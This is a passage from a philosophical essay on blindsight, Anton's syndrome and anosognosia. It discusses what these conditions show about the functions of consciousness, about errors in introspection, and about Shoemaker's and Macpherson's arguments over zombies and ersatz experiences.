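| Correct answers | 76% | 79% |
| Trials on which he reported seeing the stimuli | 43% | 3% |
| Trials on which he bet on his answer | 66% | 69% |
| Correlation between betting and being right | 0.52 | 0.30 |

If those are simple correlations across trials, GY bet on roughly 80% of his correct answers and 22% of his wrong ones in the sighted field, compared with about 76% and 42% in the blind field. This difference remained in a comparison of selected contrasts at which he was *more* accurate in the blind field.

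A weak signal cannot easily explain this result, which is some of the best evidence that awareness helps people judge their own accuracy. But it comes from one man, and his bets in the blind field still tracked his accuracy to some extent. His injury may also have damaged his experience and his judgement separately, as in the second of the three explanations of the thirsty patient. If Phillips is right that GY has faint experiences in the blind field and a strict criterion for reporting them, the experiment compares clearer experience with fainter experience. We could still learn something from it about what experience does, but not about what happens without experience.

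Michel also draws on an experiment by Persaud and Cowey. When a grating appeared in GY's blind field, he tended to choose its location even when told to avoid it. He could follow the instruction in his sighted field, but in his blind field he did worse as the contrast increased. If a weak signal were the only problem, more contrast should have helped. Michel suggests that consciousness may be needed to suppress an automatic response and follow a new rule.

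Thorat and Chopra do not accept this as evidence about awareness. When GY had to choose the grating's actual location, he was right 95% of the time in his sighted field and only 64% in his blind field, so his performance in the two fields was not equal. The experimenters did not measure this accuracy at lower contrasts, and they tested each contrast in a separate block. Michel could reply that he needs only the trend within the blind field. But Phillips's explanation, that GY picks the place with the stronger signal unless he is sure he saw something there, would produce the same trend. As the contrast rose, the grating would more often give the stronger signal, so GY would make more mistakes until the grating was clear enough for him to be sure.

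### Can matching remove too much?

Matching performance makes sense only if signal strength is separate from consciousness. Michel and Lau compare this with studying whether height helps people at basketball. A researcher should control for skin colour if it happens to correlate with height, but controlling for bone length would be absurd, because taller people just are people with longer bones. Michel and Lau think signal strength is unlike bone length because it can be separated from consciousness, as in blindsight.

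Schwitzgebel notes that height can also vary while bone length stays the same. People are one or two centimetres taller in the morning than at night, because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day. A researcher could hold bone length fixed by comparing the same players in the morning and at night, but would miss almost all of the effect of height. Similarly, energy is part of extraversion, even though some energetic people are not sociable. Signal strength might be part of consciousness in the same way. According to global workspace theory, for example, a content is conscious when it is broadly available for uses such as report, memory and planning. If telling stimuli apart is one of those uses, matching performance removes part of what the researchers want to measure.

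Michel replies that the separation between performance and consciousness in blindsight is large, since some people discriminate very well without consciousness and others discriminate very poorly with it. He adds that some differences remain after matching, such as the one in GY's betting. Everyone agrees that it would be a mistake to compare people whose eyes are open with people whose eyes are closed, so anyone who accepts weaker signals in other experiments needs a principled way to tell valid comparisons from invalid ones.

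Lau thinks the objection is about a different subject. Researchers were supposed to explain phenomenal consciousness, which Block distinguished from perceptual functions. They also want to know what consciousness is in general, including in animals and AI, not just what usually accompanies it in people. In the same way, height in general cannot be bone length, because jellyfish have height but no bones.

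Schwitzgebel suggests that people with blindsight may be like rare people who have very short bones and stand on plastic frames. Such frames would be another way of being tall, but bone length would still be part of most people's height. He grants that signal strength may turn out to be a confound, but argues that Michel and Lau cannot establish this just by showing that signal strength and experience don't always occur together.

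A commenter whom Lau calls Dave listed several ways in which signal strength, consciousness and an ability such as planning might be related. What matching does depends on which of them is right:

| How they are related | What happens when researchers match signal strength |
|---|---|
| Signal strength separately causes consciousness and planning | They remove a misleading correlation |
| Signal strength causes consciousness, which causes planning | They can still find the effect of any remaining difference in consciousness |
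| Consciousness increases signal strength, which causes planning | They hide a real effect of consciousness |
| Signal strength is part of consciousness | They remove part of consciousness |

Michel responds in detail to the third possibility, which predicts, at least in its simplest form, that signals will not be strong without consciousness. Blindsight suggests that they can be. He thinks similar points apply to the other possibilities, and that dismissing the patients as exceptions to what "typically" happens is ad hoc.

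Blindsight is much less of a problem for the second possibility. A strong signal might fail to produce experience because the injury has broken the connection between the two, leaving the patient unable to plan with the information. This is a more careful version of the original argument about the thirsty patient. Matching does no harm in this case, so Michel and Lau can recommend it without first ruling this possibility out. Schwitzgebel's worry applies only if consciousness increases signal strength or includes it. In those cases, the size of the separation in blindsight is relevant evidence, though not proof.

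### Which uses of information change?

Thorat and Chopra reviewed experiments that compare how people use information when they are aware of it and when they are not. They looked for studies designed so that a difference in signal strength alone was unlikely to explain the results. Few studies qualified, and they identify three main cases, one of which is GY's betting.

Another comes from a 2006 experiment by Tsushima and colleagues. People had to pick out two digits from a rapid stream of letters while irrelevant dots moved in the background. When 5% of the dots moved in the same direction, too few for people to tell the direction, they did much worse at the main task than when the dots moved at random. When 20% moved together, people could tell the direction, but the dots no longer measurably distracted them. The experimenters then made the dots fainter, so that more of them had to move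 together before people could tell the direction. The percentage that distracted people most also rose.

A simple rule that stronger signals distract more cannot explain this result. Tsushima and colleagues proposed that a weak signal can affect the visual system without triggering the control that would suppress it. Awareness may be part of that control, or a stronger signal may produce awareness and the control separately. The experimenters also measured awareness of the motion only indirectly, by how well people could judge its direction in a separate test.

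The third case concerns something people can apparently do without awareness. Keizer and colleagues showed people two striped patches in turn and asked them to respond to the tilt of the second. People respond more slowly when only the tilt or only the location is repeated than when both are repeated or both change, apparently because the brain has linked the two features of the first patch. This delay was 8.6 milliseconds when people could see the first patch and 5.8 milliseconds when a mask had made it invisible, and the difference was not statistically significant. The brain seems to link the features even without awareness, but the result does not show that it does so equally well.

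Some of the less secure findings suggest that awareness matters more for later decisions than for quick reactions. In an experiment by Klein and colleagues, people had to look away from a target. When they looked towards it by mistake, they were more likely to correct the movement immediately if they did not report the mistake afterwards, but they did better on the next trial if they did. The reported mistakes involved larger eye movements, however, so people may simply have had more information about them.

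Thorat and Chopra conclude that the evidence links awareness most clearly to control over attention, and more narrowly to judging one's own accuracy. They do not claim that these are the functions of consciousness, since awareness and these abilities may have a common cause. Most of the experiments are also brief, and small advantages in control could add up over longer periods.

### If there were no difference

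If researchers matched performance and found that some ability was just as good without awareness, that would count against a theory on which experience *is* that ability. For example, if Keizer's result holds up, experience cannot just be the linking of a tilt to a location. Functionalism in general would be unaffected, because other functions might be the ones that matter for experience.

Suppose researchers tested every ability they could think of and never found a difference between the conscious and unconscious conditions. That would be good reason to doubt that experience has a useful function. But the conditions would still differ functionally in at least one way, which is what people report, because the researchers would have used those reports to decide which trials were conscious. GY reported seeing far more of the stimuli on one side than on the other, and a functionalist can identify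 experience with whatever produces the difference in his reports.

Equal accuracy also falls far short of equal functional organisation. The stimuli shown to GY's sighted and blind fields differed greatly in contrast, and his brain was badly damaged on the side that served the blind field. Functionalists can expect his experience to differ between the two fields even when his scores are the same, because the processing differs.

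Finding a difference would not establish functionalism either. In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, Herzog and Doerig object to a recent theory of what consciousness does on the grounds that a system could carry out the proposed functions without being conscious. If the same is true of judging one's own accuracy, a machine might bet as well as GY does in his sighted field without experiencing anything. Experience could still be what enables people to bet this well. A functionalist has to show that nothing could have the *whole* organisation of a conscious person and lack experience, and GY's betting is no evidence for that.

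## What are people with anosognosia wrong about?

People with blindsight can do more than they think they can, whereas people with Anton's syndrome are blind but say that they see. If people with Anton's syndrome are also wrong about their own experience, their mistake matters to anyone who relies on what people say about their experiences. But someone can be wrong about whether they see without being wrong about what they experience, and most reports of the syndrome establish only that patients are wrong about whether they see.

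### Anton, Babinski and the name

The Roman philosopher Seneca described a woman called Harpaste who suddenly went blind and did not know it. She kept asking her attendant to move her to other rooms, saying hers were too dark. In *When visual metacognition fails*, a 2024 review of people who do not notice a loss of sight, Michel, Gao and colleagues count this as the first description of Anton's syndrome.

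The modern name comes from Gabriel Anton, a neuropsychiatrist in Graz who published a series of detailed cases in the late 1890s. His best known paper in the series, from 1899, concerned patients who were unaware that damage to the cortex had made them blind or deaf. Anton had noticed the same unawareness in some paralysed people who had lost the sense of their own movements. He called such patients mentally blind to their defects, according to Viader's history of the subject, *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*. He did not try to explain the phenomenon, and he warned that these patients' state of mind is particularly hard to imagine.

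The French neurologist Joseph Babinski coined the word "anosognosia" in a talk in Paris on 11 June 1914, which he published as *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia*. He described two women who were paralysed on the left side and denied it. He said that these patients did not know, or *appeared* not to know, about the paralysis, and he left open whether they were pretending. Several colleagues in the audience had seen similar cases but never published them. Babinski had also met patients who knew they were paralysed but seemed not to care, which he called "anosodiaphoria". Neurologists now use "anosognosia" for unawareness of almost any deficit.

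Anton's syndrome is rare. A systematic review by Abdul-Rahman, Sanker and Chaurasia (2024) found 72 cases in 64 studies. Most patients have damage to the occipital lobes on both sides of the brain, usually from a stroke. In a few, a tumour, for example, has damaged the visual pathway before it reaches the cortex, and these patients tend to have frontal damage as well. The blindness usually starts suddenly, and patients slowly come to recognise it over days, weeks or occasionally years.

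### What H. S. said

H. S., the woman who said she could see a white coat, had gone blind after strokes in the arteries supplying the back of the brain on both sides. Scans showed that almost nothing was left of her primary visual cortex. Goldenberg, Müllbacher and Nowak (1995) published her case in *Imagery without perception*, and their conversations with her show how she arrived at some of her answers.

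With the fan in front of the doctor's face, H. S. claimed to see the whole face and not just the eyes. She thought he wore no glasses, though she was not sure, and she did not think he had a beard. She told him he had a bit of a tan and a normal haircut. These sound like sensible guesses about what a doctor looks like, yet she said without hesitation that she could see the face.

She was more cautious about the scissors while the doctor was still opening and shutting them in front of her. She asked whether they were scissors, and said that she saw them "only vaguely" and had "guessed a little". She described them with confidence only after he had hidden them under the table. By then he had asked about "these scissors", so she knew that her guess was right.

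On another occasion, the doctor held up a comb and H. S. took it for an exercise book. She thought there was writing on the cover but did not know what it was. When he asked more, she said that the letters were small and that none were capitals. When he suggested that the script was Latin, she said it was. He asked whether the image might come from her memory and there might be no exercise book. She replied, "I do see that there is an exercise book."

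H. S. recognised that her visual sensations were unlike ordinary sight, but she insisted that they were visual and would not accept that they were only mental images.

### Four possible mistakes

Someone in her position could be wrong about at least four things:

- whether her eyes and brain still enable her to see;
- whether she sees a particular object, such as the scissors;
- whether she is having a visual experience at all;
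- what that experience is like, for example how clear or detailed it is.

A doctor can check the first two with a fan and a pair of scissors, and H. S. was plainly wrong about both. The other two are much harder to check. A person who hallucinates scissors is not seeing scissors, but she is right to say she is having a visual experience. The doctor's tests could not rule out that H. S. had something like a picture of scissors in her mind.

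The clinical record therefore establishes that patients are wrong about whether they can see, but leaves open whether they are also wrong about their experience. The two main interpretations of Anton's syndrome disagree about the latter.

### Imagery or confabulation?

Goldenberg and his colleagues thought that H. S. had real visual imagery. Her claims to see things often came from something she had heard or touched, and they proposed that her brain had translated these sensations into mental pictures. They suggested that she may have believed she could see because she confused the pictures with real perceptions. They quoted an older account of a patient who heard someone light a match, or felt its warmth, and believed that he saw it.

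H. S. could answer questions about the shapes of letters and the shapes and colours of objects, which suggests that she could still form mental images. Chatterjee and Southwood (1995), in *Cortical blindness and visual imagery*, studied three other patients with cortical blindness and concluded that people can picture things from memory without primary visual cortex. Goldenberg and colleagues did not rule out that imagery depends on surviving islands of this area, because they knew of no patient with the syndrome in whom the whole area had certainly been destroyed.

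Macpherson prefers the other interpretation, that the patients have no visual experience and confabulate, which means they make false reports without intending to deceive. When information or experience is missing, people with some kinds of brain damage fill the gap with whatever fits their other beliefs. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected often do this when asked to explain an action that the speaking hemisphere has no information about. On this interpretation, H. S. reports seeing a doctor's white coat and the handles of scissors because she knows that doctors wear white coats and that scissors have handles.

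The two interpretations agree about her eyesight and disagree about her experience.

| Question | If H. S. has imagery | If H. S. confabulates |
|---|---|---|
| Can she still see? | Wrong | Wrong |
| Does she see the scissors? | Wrong | Wrong |
| Is she having a visual experience? | Right, if imagery counts as one | Wrong |
| What is it like? | Partly right: unlike normal sight, but she denies that it is imagery | There is no visual experience to describe |

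H. S. would be wrong about whether she has a visual experience only if she were confabulating. This is why Macpherson's case matters to her reply to Shoemaker, though on her own theory of introspection such patients make no genuine judgement about whether they have visual experiences.

Imagery fits the two-factor theory, the standard account of delusions. A delusion is a false belief that someone keeps despite overwhelming evidence against it. On this theory, one factor explains where the belief comes from and another explains why the person keeps it. In the Capgras delusion, for instance, a man may feel no familiarity when he looks at his wife, and so suspect that she is an impostor. A second fault, in his reasoning, then stops him from rejecting this idea when everyone tells him it is false. In Anton's syndrome, visual imagery would prompt the patient's belief that they can see, and a fault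 in reasoning would stop them from giving it up when doctors show them evidence against it.

Macpherson accepts that explaining the syndrome may require two or more factors. She doubts only that one of them is a conscious visual experience. She gives three reasons for this doubt but does not claim that they are conclusive.

### The comparison with Charles Bonnet syndrome

People with failing eyes can have visual experiences without believing that they are seeing what is in front of them. In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some or all of their sight, but are otherwise mentally healthy, have vivid hallucinations of things like faces, animals and flowers. Most know that these things are not there. Macpherson argues that visual experience therefore does not fully explain why people with Anton's syndrome think they can see. People with Anton's syndrome tend to describe their experiences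 as vague or blurry, so the difference is not that their experiences are more convincing. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome generally can't control their hallucinations, so that is not how they recognise them either.

Her figures come from *Visual hallucinations in psychologically normal people* (1996), for which Teunisse, Cruysberg and colleagues interviewed 60 people with the syndrome. Of these, 49 (82%) said that they had always known immediately that the hallucinations were unreal. The other 11 had sometimes briefly believed a hallucination, but only when it showed ordinary things that fitted the scene. One woman saw cows in the meadow outside her window in the middle of winter and complained to her maid about the farmer's cruelty. The maid saw no cows, and the woman, embarrassed, admitted that she could no longer trust her eyes.

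The researchers included only patients with at least partial insight and no delusions, but this had little effect on the figure. They screened 505 people with poor sight and turned away only one person who hallucinated, partly for lack of insight. Including that person would have lowered the figure from 82% to 80%.

Results were more mixed in a later study, *Epidemiology and phenomenology of the Charles Bonnet syndrome in low-vision patients* (Christoph, Boden and colleagues, 2024). Of the 13 people it found with the syndrome, six had realised at once that the images were unreal, six had not realised at first, and there was no answer for one. The sample is very small, and people who are deceived at first usually work it out quickly. H. S., by contrast, still insisted that there was an exercise book after her doctor had suggested that there wasn't.

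It matters more that the people in Teunisse's study were not completely blind. They attended a clinic that supplied reading aids, and most could presumably still see the room in which a hallucinated figure appeared. H. S. had no real sight to compare her images with, so someone in her position might find it much harder to tell that they were not perceptions.

The two-factor theory also has a simple answer. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have strange experiences but reason normally about them, so they have only one of the two factors. Michel and colleagues suggest that the missing factor is a failure of reality monitoring, the ability to tell sensory signals the brain generates from those that come from outside. Two studies of brain lesions in Anton's syndrome weakly support this, because the damaged areas connect to frontal and cingulate regions that seem to be involved in reality monitoring,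 but neither study showed that the patients were bad at it.

So the comparison shows that visual experience cannot be the whole explanation of Anton's syndrome. It does not show that the patients have none.

### Strange experiences or ordinary imagination?

Macpherson's other two reasons concern what the patients say. H. S. claimed to see the doctor's eyes but was unsure whether the doctor was wearing glasses. What she said she saw also depended on noises, on what people told her and on leading questions. One would expect this from someone who was guessing rather than describing a visual experience.

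Perhaps, though, her experience itself changed whenever she learned something new. Goldenberg and colleagues thought they could produce visual sensations in H. S. by telling her something was in front of her. Macpherson replies that this would be a very odd way to experience the world. The doctor would suddenly look bald when someone called him bald, then long-haired when someone else said this was a lie. Anyone who saw such things would surely be disturbed and mention it, but people with Anton's syndrome do not.

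This would be odd for sight, and even for a hallucination that looked like sight, but it is much less odd for imagination. If you hear a snipping sound, you may well picture a pair of scissors. You can picture a friend's face without having settled whether she is wearing her glasses, and if someone reminds you that she has cut her hair, the picture changes without alarming you. If H. S. had ordinary visual imagery and mistook it for sight, her reports might be as patchy and suggestible as they were. It would still be strange that this did not trouble her, but the fault in reality monitoring would have to explain that anyway.

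The evidence *for* imagery is not strong either. H. S. answered questions about shapes and colours correctly, but people without mental images can do this kind of task too, so her success doesn't show that she pictured anything. Even if she could form images when a tester asked about the letter B, she may not have been forming one when she told the doctor that she saw his face.

Macpherson adds that confabulation is the simpler explanation because it requires no extra visual experience. But it has to explain why H. S. insisted that her sensations were visual and also unlike normal sight. What she told her doctors fits two accounts. She may have been trying to make sense of her own poor performance, as other patients do when they blame the lighting or the wrong pair of glasses, or she may have been describing imagery fairly accurately.

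Other patients fit neither interpretation as well as she does. When a doctor held up some fingers and asked one blind man how many there were, the man said he couldn't attempt to tell. The doctor pointed out that he had claimed to see well, and the man raised his voice and insisted that he *could* see well. He didn't describe any fingers, so he wasn't inventing them, and there is no reason to think he was imagining them. He was wrong about his eyesight, but nothing he said shows what he thought he was experiencing at that moment.

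Michel and colleagues conclude that imagery explains some cases of Anton's syndrome but not others. They note that if every patient had imagery, recovering patients should say that the images have stopped, or that they now realise the images were imaginary. Patients don't specifically report this.

### Missing half the world

Anton's syndrome is the most dramatic failure to notice blindness, but milder failures are common. Michel and colleagues collected studies of people who had lost half of their visual field, usually after a stroke. Estimates of how many were unaware of the loss ranged from 19% to 88%, with others at 41%, 55%, 62% and 85%.

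Part of the variation may come from when researchers tested people. The study with the lowest figure tested them within a week of the stroke, and the one that found 62% tested them within a day. These patients rarely confabulate, and they often accept that they have lost some sight once a doctor maps their visual field and shows them the result. Even so, some remain unaware for months.

Diseases of the eye can have a similar effect. Macular degeneration destroys the centre of the retina and eventually leaves a blind patch in the middle of the visual field. In a study of 153 people with the disease, 56% did not know they had blind patches affecting both eyes together, though some patches were up to 30 degrees across. Other studies found rates of 84% and 98%.

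Michel and colleagues also cite an official US estimate that only half of the people with the most common form of glaucoma know that they have it. This is weaker evidence, because not knowing that you have a disease is different from not noticing what it has done to your vision. Glaucoma can take 10 to 15 years to develop, and someone in its early stages may have lost very little sight. Still, some patients say that their sight is better than it was before they had glaucoma.

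People can also fail to notice that they have lost colour vision. One man said all the coloured objects his doctors showed him were greyish. He was astonished when they told him what was wrong, and he blamed poor lighting. When they asked whether he had found it difficult to eat colourless food, he said not at all, because you just know what colour your food is, and spinach is green. He became aware of the problem as his colour vision slowly returned over two months.

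It is not obvious that this man was wrong about his experience. When someone asked him about the objects, he said that they looked grey, and they presumably did. He was wrong about the cause, and he had failed to notice that anything had changed. (Carota and Calabrese's patient, who could still name most colours, was nearly the reverse.)

The same caution applies to half-field blindness. A patient who reports no problem has missed a large change in their experience, but may not have formed a false belief about it, because they may never have considered how far their visual field extends. Most people never notice the natural blind spot in each eye, but few believe that they don't have one. The studies therefore show that people often fail to notice what is missing from their experience. If Macpherson is right, H. S. instead claimed to have an experience that she did not have.

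### Expectation, comparison and judgement

The neurologist David Levine suggested in 1990 why a loss of sight is easy to miss. A sensation makes itself known immediately, but an absence of sensation has to be discovered. Michel and colleagues break this discovery down into three steps:

1. **Expectation.** The brain forms an expectation of what normal vision would be like.
2. **Comparison.** It compares this with the visual signals it is receiving. A mismatch produces an error signal.
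3. **Judgement.** A system that monitors the person's own mental states uses the error signal to revise their belief about how well they can see.

If any step fails, the person goes on believing that their vision is fine. In the authors' slogan, "no news is good news".

The expectation may be missing because the injury that took away the person's sight also took away their ability to imagine or remember seeing. A man who has lost colour vision might try to recall how his kitchen used to look, picture it in grey, and conclude that nothing has changed. In slow diseases such as glaucoma, the expectation may instead change gradually with the person's failing sight, so that the two always match.

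The comparison can go wrong if the brain fills the gap with its own images and treats them as signals from the eyes. Michel and colleagues think this may be what happened to H. S. Finally, the expectation and the comparison may both be intact while damage to the monitoring system prevents the judgement. This might explain why the rare patients whose blindness comes from damage earlier in the visual pathway than the cortex also tend to have frontal damage. People who do not notice that they are blind in half of their visual field are also more overconfident than other patients when they solve riddles, though they may have been overconfident before the stroke.

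Surprisingly, the account implies that people should find a partial loss easier to notice than a complete one, because they need some working visual machinery to form an expectation. This fits the cases of several patients who, like the man with the grey spinach, discovered what they had lost only as it began to come back. But a patient who is recovering some sight has also had more time to bump into things, and other parts of the brain may be recovering too. The evidence would be stronger if patients with partial losses noticed them sooner than patients with complete losses who were otherwise equally well.

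Because the account has three steps that can fail, it can be made to fit almost any single patient after the fact. To test it, researchers would need to find out separately which step had failed. If people can lose nearly all of primary visual cortex and still picture things, as the cases of H. S. and Chatterjee and Southwood's patients suggest, then losing sight does not automatically remove the expectation, and a patient who can't form one must have some further damage.

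Michel and colleagues do not think that any of the older explanations covers every case:

- **Denial as a way of coping** does not fit people who accept the loss as soon as a doctor demonstrates it.
- **Inattention to one side of space** often accompanies half-field blindness, but either can occur without the other, and it could not hide a loss of colour or a blind patch in the centre.
- **Poor memory** might make patients forget their failures, but most people with Anton's syndrome learn in time that they are blind and do not slip back.

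### Paralysis, and knowing without saying

Babinski's original patients were paralysed, not blind, and researchers have studied unawareness of paralysis much more than unawareness of blindness. Unawareness of paralysis most often affects people whose left side is paralysed after damage to the right hemisphere, as Babinski suspected.

One explanation resembles the comparison step in vision. People normally discover that an arm is paralysed when they intend to move it and it stays still. If the brain does not pass the intention to the areas that register movement, there is no mismatch to notice. On the two-factor theory, something must also stop the person from learning about the paralysis in other ways, such as by seeing the arm lie still or hearing the doctor's diagnosis. Loss of feeling in the arm can contribute, but it is not always the main cause. According to *The ABCs of Anosognosia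 for Hemiplegia*, some patients lose only a little of their sense of where their limbs are, and their main problem is forming or checking beliefs.

Some of these people seem to know about the paralysis in one way but not in another. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* reports that they deny it in words but act in ways that suggest some part of them takes it into account. People who don't notice that they are blind in half of their visual field may likewise turn their heads more often towards the blind side.

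Hainselin and colleagues, who summarise their results in a box in Viader's article, found something similar for memory in people with sudden, temporary amnesia. They asked 36 people during an episode whether they had a memory problem, and 31 did not report one. Of these, 20 acknowledged one after failing to recall a story, but 11 still did not. Yet the patients were anxious and sadder than usual. The researchers describe them as feeling that something is wrong without knowing what.

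It can be hard to tell what a patient with anosognosia believes, because their words may express one belief while their actions or moods reflect another. Sometimes, though, words and actions agree. Maddula, Lutton and Keegan (2009), in *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease*, describe a blind woman of 83 who denied that she had lost her sight, gave false accounts of her surroundings and walked into objects. Someone who knew she was blind would presumably have felt her way, so this woman probably did believe that she could see. Her collisions don't show whether she was having a visual experience, or whether she thought she was.

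## Could someone wrongly believe that they have an experience?

H. S. told her doctors that she had visual sensations. If Macpherson is right that she was confabulating, she had none, so she was wrong about having a visual experience. Many philosophers have thought this mistake impossible, because they think you can be wrong about whether there are scissors on the table but not about whether you seem to see some. The philosopher Patricia Churchland used Anton's syndrome against this view in 1988. The syndrome also matters to the debate about zombies, because a well-known argument against them depends on what would follow if people could be wrong about having experiences.

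### Shoemaker's argument

Shoemaker published the argument in 1975. Suppose that pain causes people to judge that they are in pain. Ersatz pain, which does not feel like anything, would have the same effect, so people with ersatz pain would wrongly judge that they were in a state that felt nasty. Shoemaker asked what right the rest of us would then have to assume that we were any different.

He concluded that ersatz states are not even logically possible. Macpherson extends his reasoning to zombies:

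1. If zombies are possible, then ersatz states are possible.
2. If ersatz states are possible, then we do not know whether we have experiences.
3. We do know whether we have experiences.
4. So ersatz states are not possible (from 2 and 3).
5. So zombies are not possible (from 1 and 4).

Steps 4 and 5 both have the form "if A, then B; not B; so not A", so the argument is valid. Anyone who thinks zombies are possible has to reject one of the first three claims. The first seems true by definition, since a zombie has an ersatz state wherever its human twin has an experience. The third is very hard to give up, so most of the dispute is about the second.

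In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, Block (1980) describes a body that might have ersatz pain. It looks like yours but has a little man inside its head. He reads the incoming signals from a bank of lights, looks them up in an enormous table that describes you, and presses the buttons that the table prescribes. When you have a headache and call for aspirin, the body calls for aspirin too, though the little man has no headache.

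Block thinks Shoemaker relied on a causal theory of knowledge, on which we can know about a feature only if it affects what happens. If ersatz pain has the same effects as real pain, the feel of pain seems to make no difference, so nobody could know about it, just as nobody could know the colour of the wires in a computer that no one can open.

Block replies with an example that he later used against Farah. A hydraulic computer needs its fluid, even though an electrical computer can do the same work without any. Saying that the feel of pain "makes no difference" could mean that your own pain could lose its feel and still have the same effects, or only that some other state, without any feel, could have those effects. The possibility of ersatz pain implies only the second, and Block thinks it begs the question to assume that we could not know about a feature that another state could lack and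 still have the same effects.

This answers the causal version of the argument well, but a simpler worry remains. Someone with ersatz pain would be just as convinced as you are that they are in pain, so how do you know that you have anything more than the conviction?

### The same mistake in a real patient

This worry requires only a person who wrongly judges that they are having an experience, not a zombie. On Macpherson's interpretation, H. S. seems to be such a person. If so, the error that Shoemaker found intolerable already happens to real patients. Yet hearing about H. S. does not make sighted people wonder whether they have visual experiences. If we still know that we have them, the mere possibility of this error does not destroy that knowledge.

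Macpherson does not count the patients as being in ersatz states, or as zombies, since they presumably still have experiences of sound and touch. They resemble such cases only in apparently making a false judgement. But she does imagine a "pure" case in which someone deadens a patient's other senses, so that the patient has no experiences at all but still claims to have a visual one.

She adds that even if she is wrong about the actual patients, studying them suggests that the laws of nature allow such a case. This is much weaker evidence, because if every patient turned out to have imagery, we would have a clear description of the error but no reason to think that a human brain could produce it.

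### Macpherson's disjunctive theory

One could say that knowledge does not require error to be impossible. People know things by sight even though hallucinations happen, perhaps because sight is generally reliable. Macpherson thinks this is not enough for knowledge of our own minds, because it shows only that we have knowledge if introspection is reliable. She imagines being the only person on Earth who is not a zombie. Most introspection would then lead to false beliefs, but she thinks she would still know that she had experiences. She does not argue for this intuition and accepts that some will reject it.

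Macpherson's own theory adapts an idea about perception called disjunctivism. Seeing an apple and hallucinating one may seem exactly the same to you, but disjunctivists say they are different kinds of state, because the apple itself is part of the state of seeing it. Macpherson does not accept this view of perception, but she accepts a similar one about introspection and distinguishes a good case from a bad one.

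In the good case, you have an experience, such as seeing red, and judge by introspection that you are having it. The felt quality of the experience is literally part of this judgement. You therefore cannot make the judgement without having the experience, so it cannot be false. If you then introspect this judgement, the felt quality becomes part of the further judgement you make about it too.

In the bad case, you do not have the experience. You enter a state that has no felt quality of red, but that you cannot tell apart from the genuine judgement by reflection alone. Macpherson calls this state a pseudo-judgement. It may lead you to say the same words as the genuine judgement would. Thinking harder will not reveal the mistake, because introspecting a pseudo-judgement only produces another one.

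On this theory, H. S. never falsely *judges* that she is having a visual experience. She can remember what seeing was like and entertain the thought that she is seeing now, but without a visual experience that thought is not an introspective judgement. This sounds strange, since she insists that she is seeing. Macpherson offers a milder version, in which pseudo-judgements count as judgements but are very different from the "full-blown" kind, which contain an experience. Macpherson suspects that the choice between the two versions matters little. The milder one seems preferable, because it does not require us to deny that H. S. has an opinion about something she argued over with her doctor.

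The theory answers the sceptical worry by claiming that you may be able to tell that you are in one state even if you could not tell that you were in the opposite state. A sober person can often know that they are sober, although someone who is very drunk may be unable to tell that they are drunk. Similarly, you can sometimes know that you are awake, although you often cannot tell that you are dreaming while you dream. So even if H. S. cannot discover by reflection that she is in the bad case, a sighted person may be able to know that they are in the good one.

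These comparisons suit H. S. better than they suit a zombie. Alcohol and sleep impair people's ability to judge their own condition, and a brain injury might do so too, but a zombie reasons exactly as well as we do. Macpherson can say that we differ from the zombie in having the experience. This should satisfy someone who already accepts that they are directly aware of their experiences, but it will not help anyone who has started to doubt that, since a zombie would give the same answer in the same words.

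### Which zombies are left?

Macpherson agrees with Shoemaker that some zombies are impossible, but thinks others are possible, depending on how we describe the functional role of an experience. If we say that pain causes the *judgement* that one is in pain, a zombie cannot have a state with that role, because the judgement would have to contain a real pain. She calls a zombie that is supposed to match us even in this respect "unlimited", and says it is impossible. More loosely, we could say that pain causes either that judgement or something the subject cannot tell apart from it. A "limited" zombie needs to match us only on this looser description, and she thinks such zombies are possible. She thinks people who claim to conceive of unlimited zombies are really conceiving of limited ones.

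| | Experience | What leads them to say "I am having a visual experience" | Status, according to Macpherson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted person | Visual and other kinds | A judgement that contains the experience | Actual |
| H. S., if she confabulates | Other kinds only | A pseudo-judgement | Probably actual |
| Limited zombie | None | A pseudo-judgement | Possible |
| Unlimited zombie | None | A judgement that would have to contain an experience | Impossible |

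Macpherson says that in a 1981 article Shoemaker had already distinguished roles that include introspective beliefs from roles that do not. His reply to Block, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*, appeared the same year.

Macpherson's compromise gives functionalists less than it seems to. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation does not mention judgements, so it leaves open that a limited zombie could match a person neuron for neuron. If such a zombie is possible, the identity and necessity claims are false. Macpherson can rule out the unlimited zombie only because she includes experience in the role that the zombie has to fill, and a role that includes experience is not purely functional.

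Her argument doesn't refute the claim that functional organisation fixes conscious experience by natural law. Her only evidence for limited zombies is that we can conceive of them and that some patients make the same kind of error, but those patients' brains are organised differently from ours.

### Did H. S. really believe it?

All this assumes that someone with Anton's syndrome lacks visual experience but sincerely claims to have it. Allen-Hermanson (2017), in *Introspection, Anton's Syndrome, and Human Echolocation*, doubts that anyone has shown both in the same patient. Some patients may have imagery, and so be right that they are having a visual experience. Others may not fully believe what they say. When doctors point out a mistake, patients often accept it and blame the lighting or their glasses, which might mean that at some level they know they are blind.

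The second suggestion is weaker. Sighted people also blame the lighting, usually sincerely. A patient could also have some inkling of being blind and still believe, most of the time, that they were having visual experiences. Allen-Hermanson accepts that insincerity is a poor explanation in H. S.'s case. As Goldenberg and colleagues pointed out, someone trying to hide her blindness would be unlikely to tell her doctors that what she saw was blurred and far away.

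But Allen-Hermanson does not need one explanation for every patient, because Anton's syndrome may not be a single condition. A clear counterexample would be a patient with no imagery and no hidden awareness of being blind, and it is uncertain whether doctors have ever seen one.

Allen-Hermanson also thinks that we should be very slow to overrule what people say about their experiences. Doctors once mistook curare, a paralysing drug, for an anaesthetic, and kept using it although patients protested that they had been awake and in agony during surgery. This is an excellent reason to listen to patients who report pain, but it is not evidence that H. S. had visual experiences, and doubting in a journal that she had them would not have hurt her.

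It is difficult to check whether someone is wrong about having an experience. If a man believes that aliens are invading, his psychiatrist can look for spaceships, but she can't look for a visual experience in the same way. Caporuscio (2023) makes this comparison in *Is Feeling Believing?* and concludes that it remains controversial whether Anton's syndrome is a delusion about one's own experience. However, Caporuscio thinks the damage to the visual cortex and the influence of background knowledge on patients' reports are reasons to take the possibility seriously.

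### What kind of mistake would it be?

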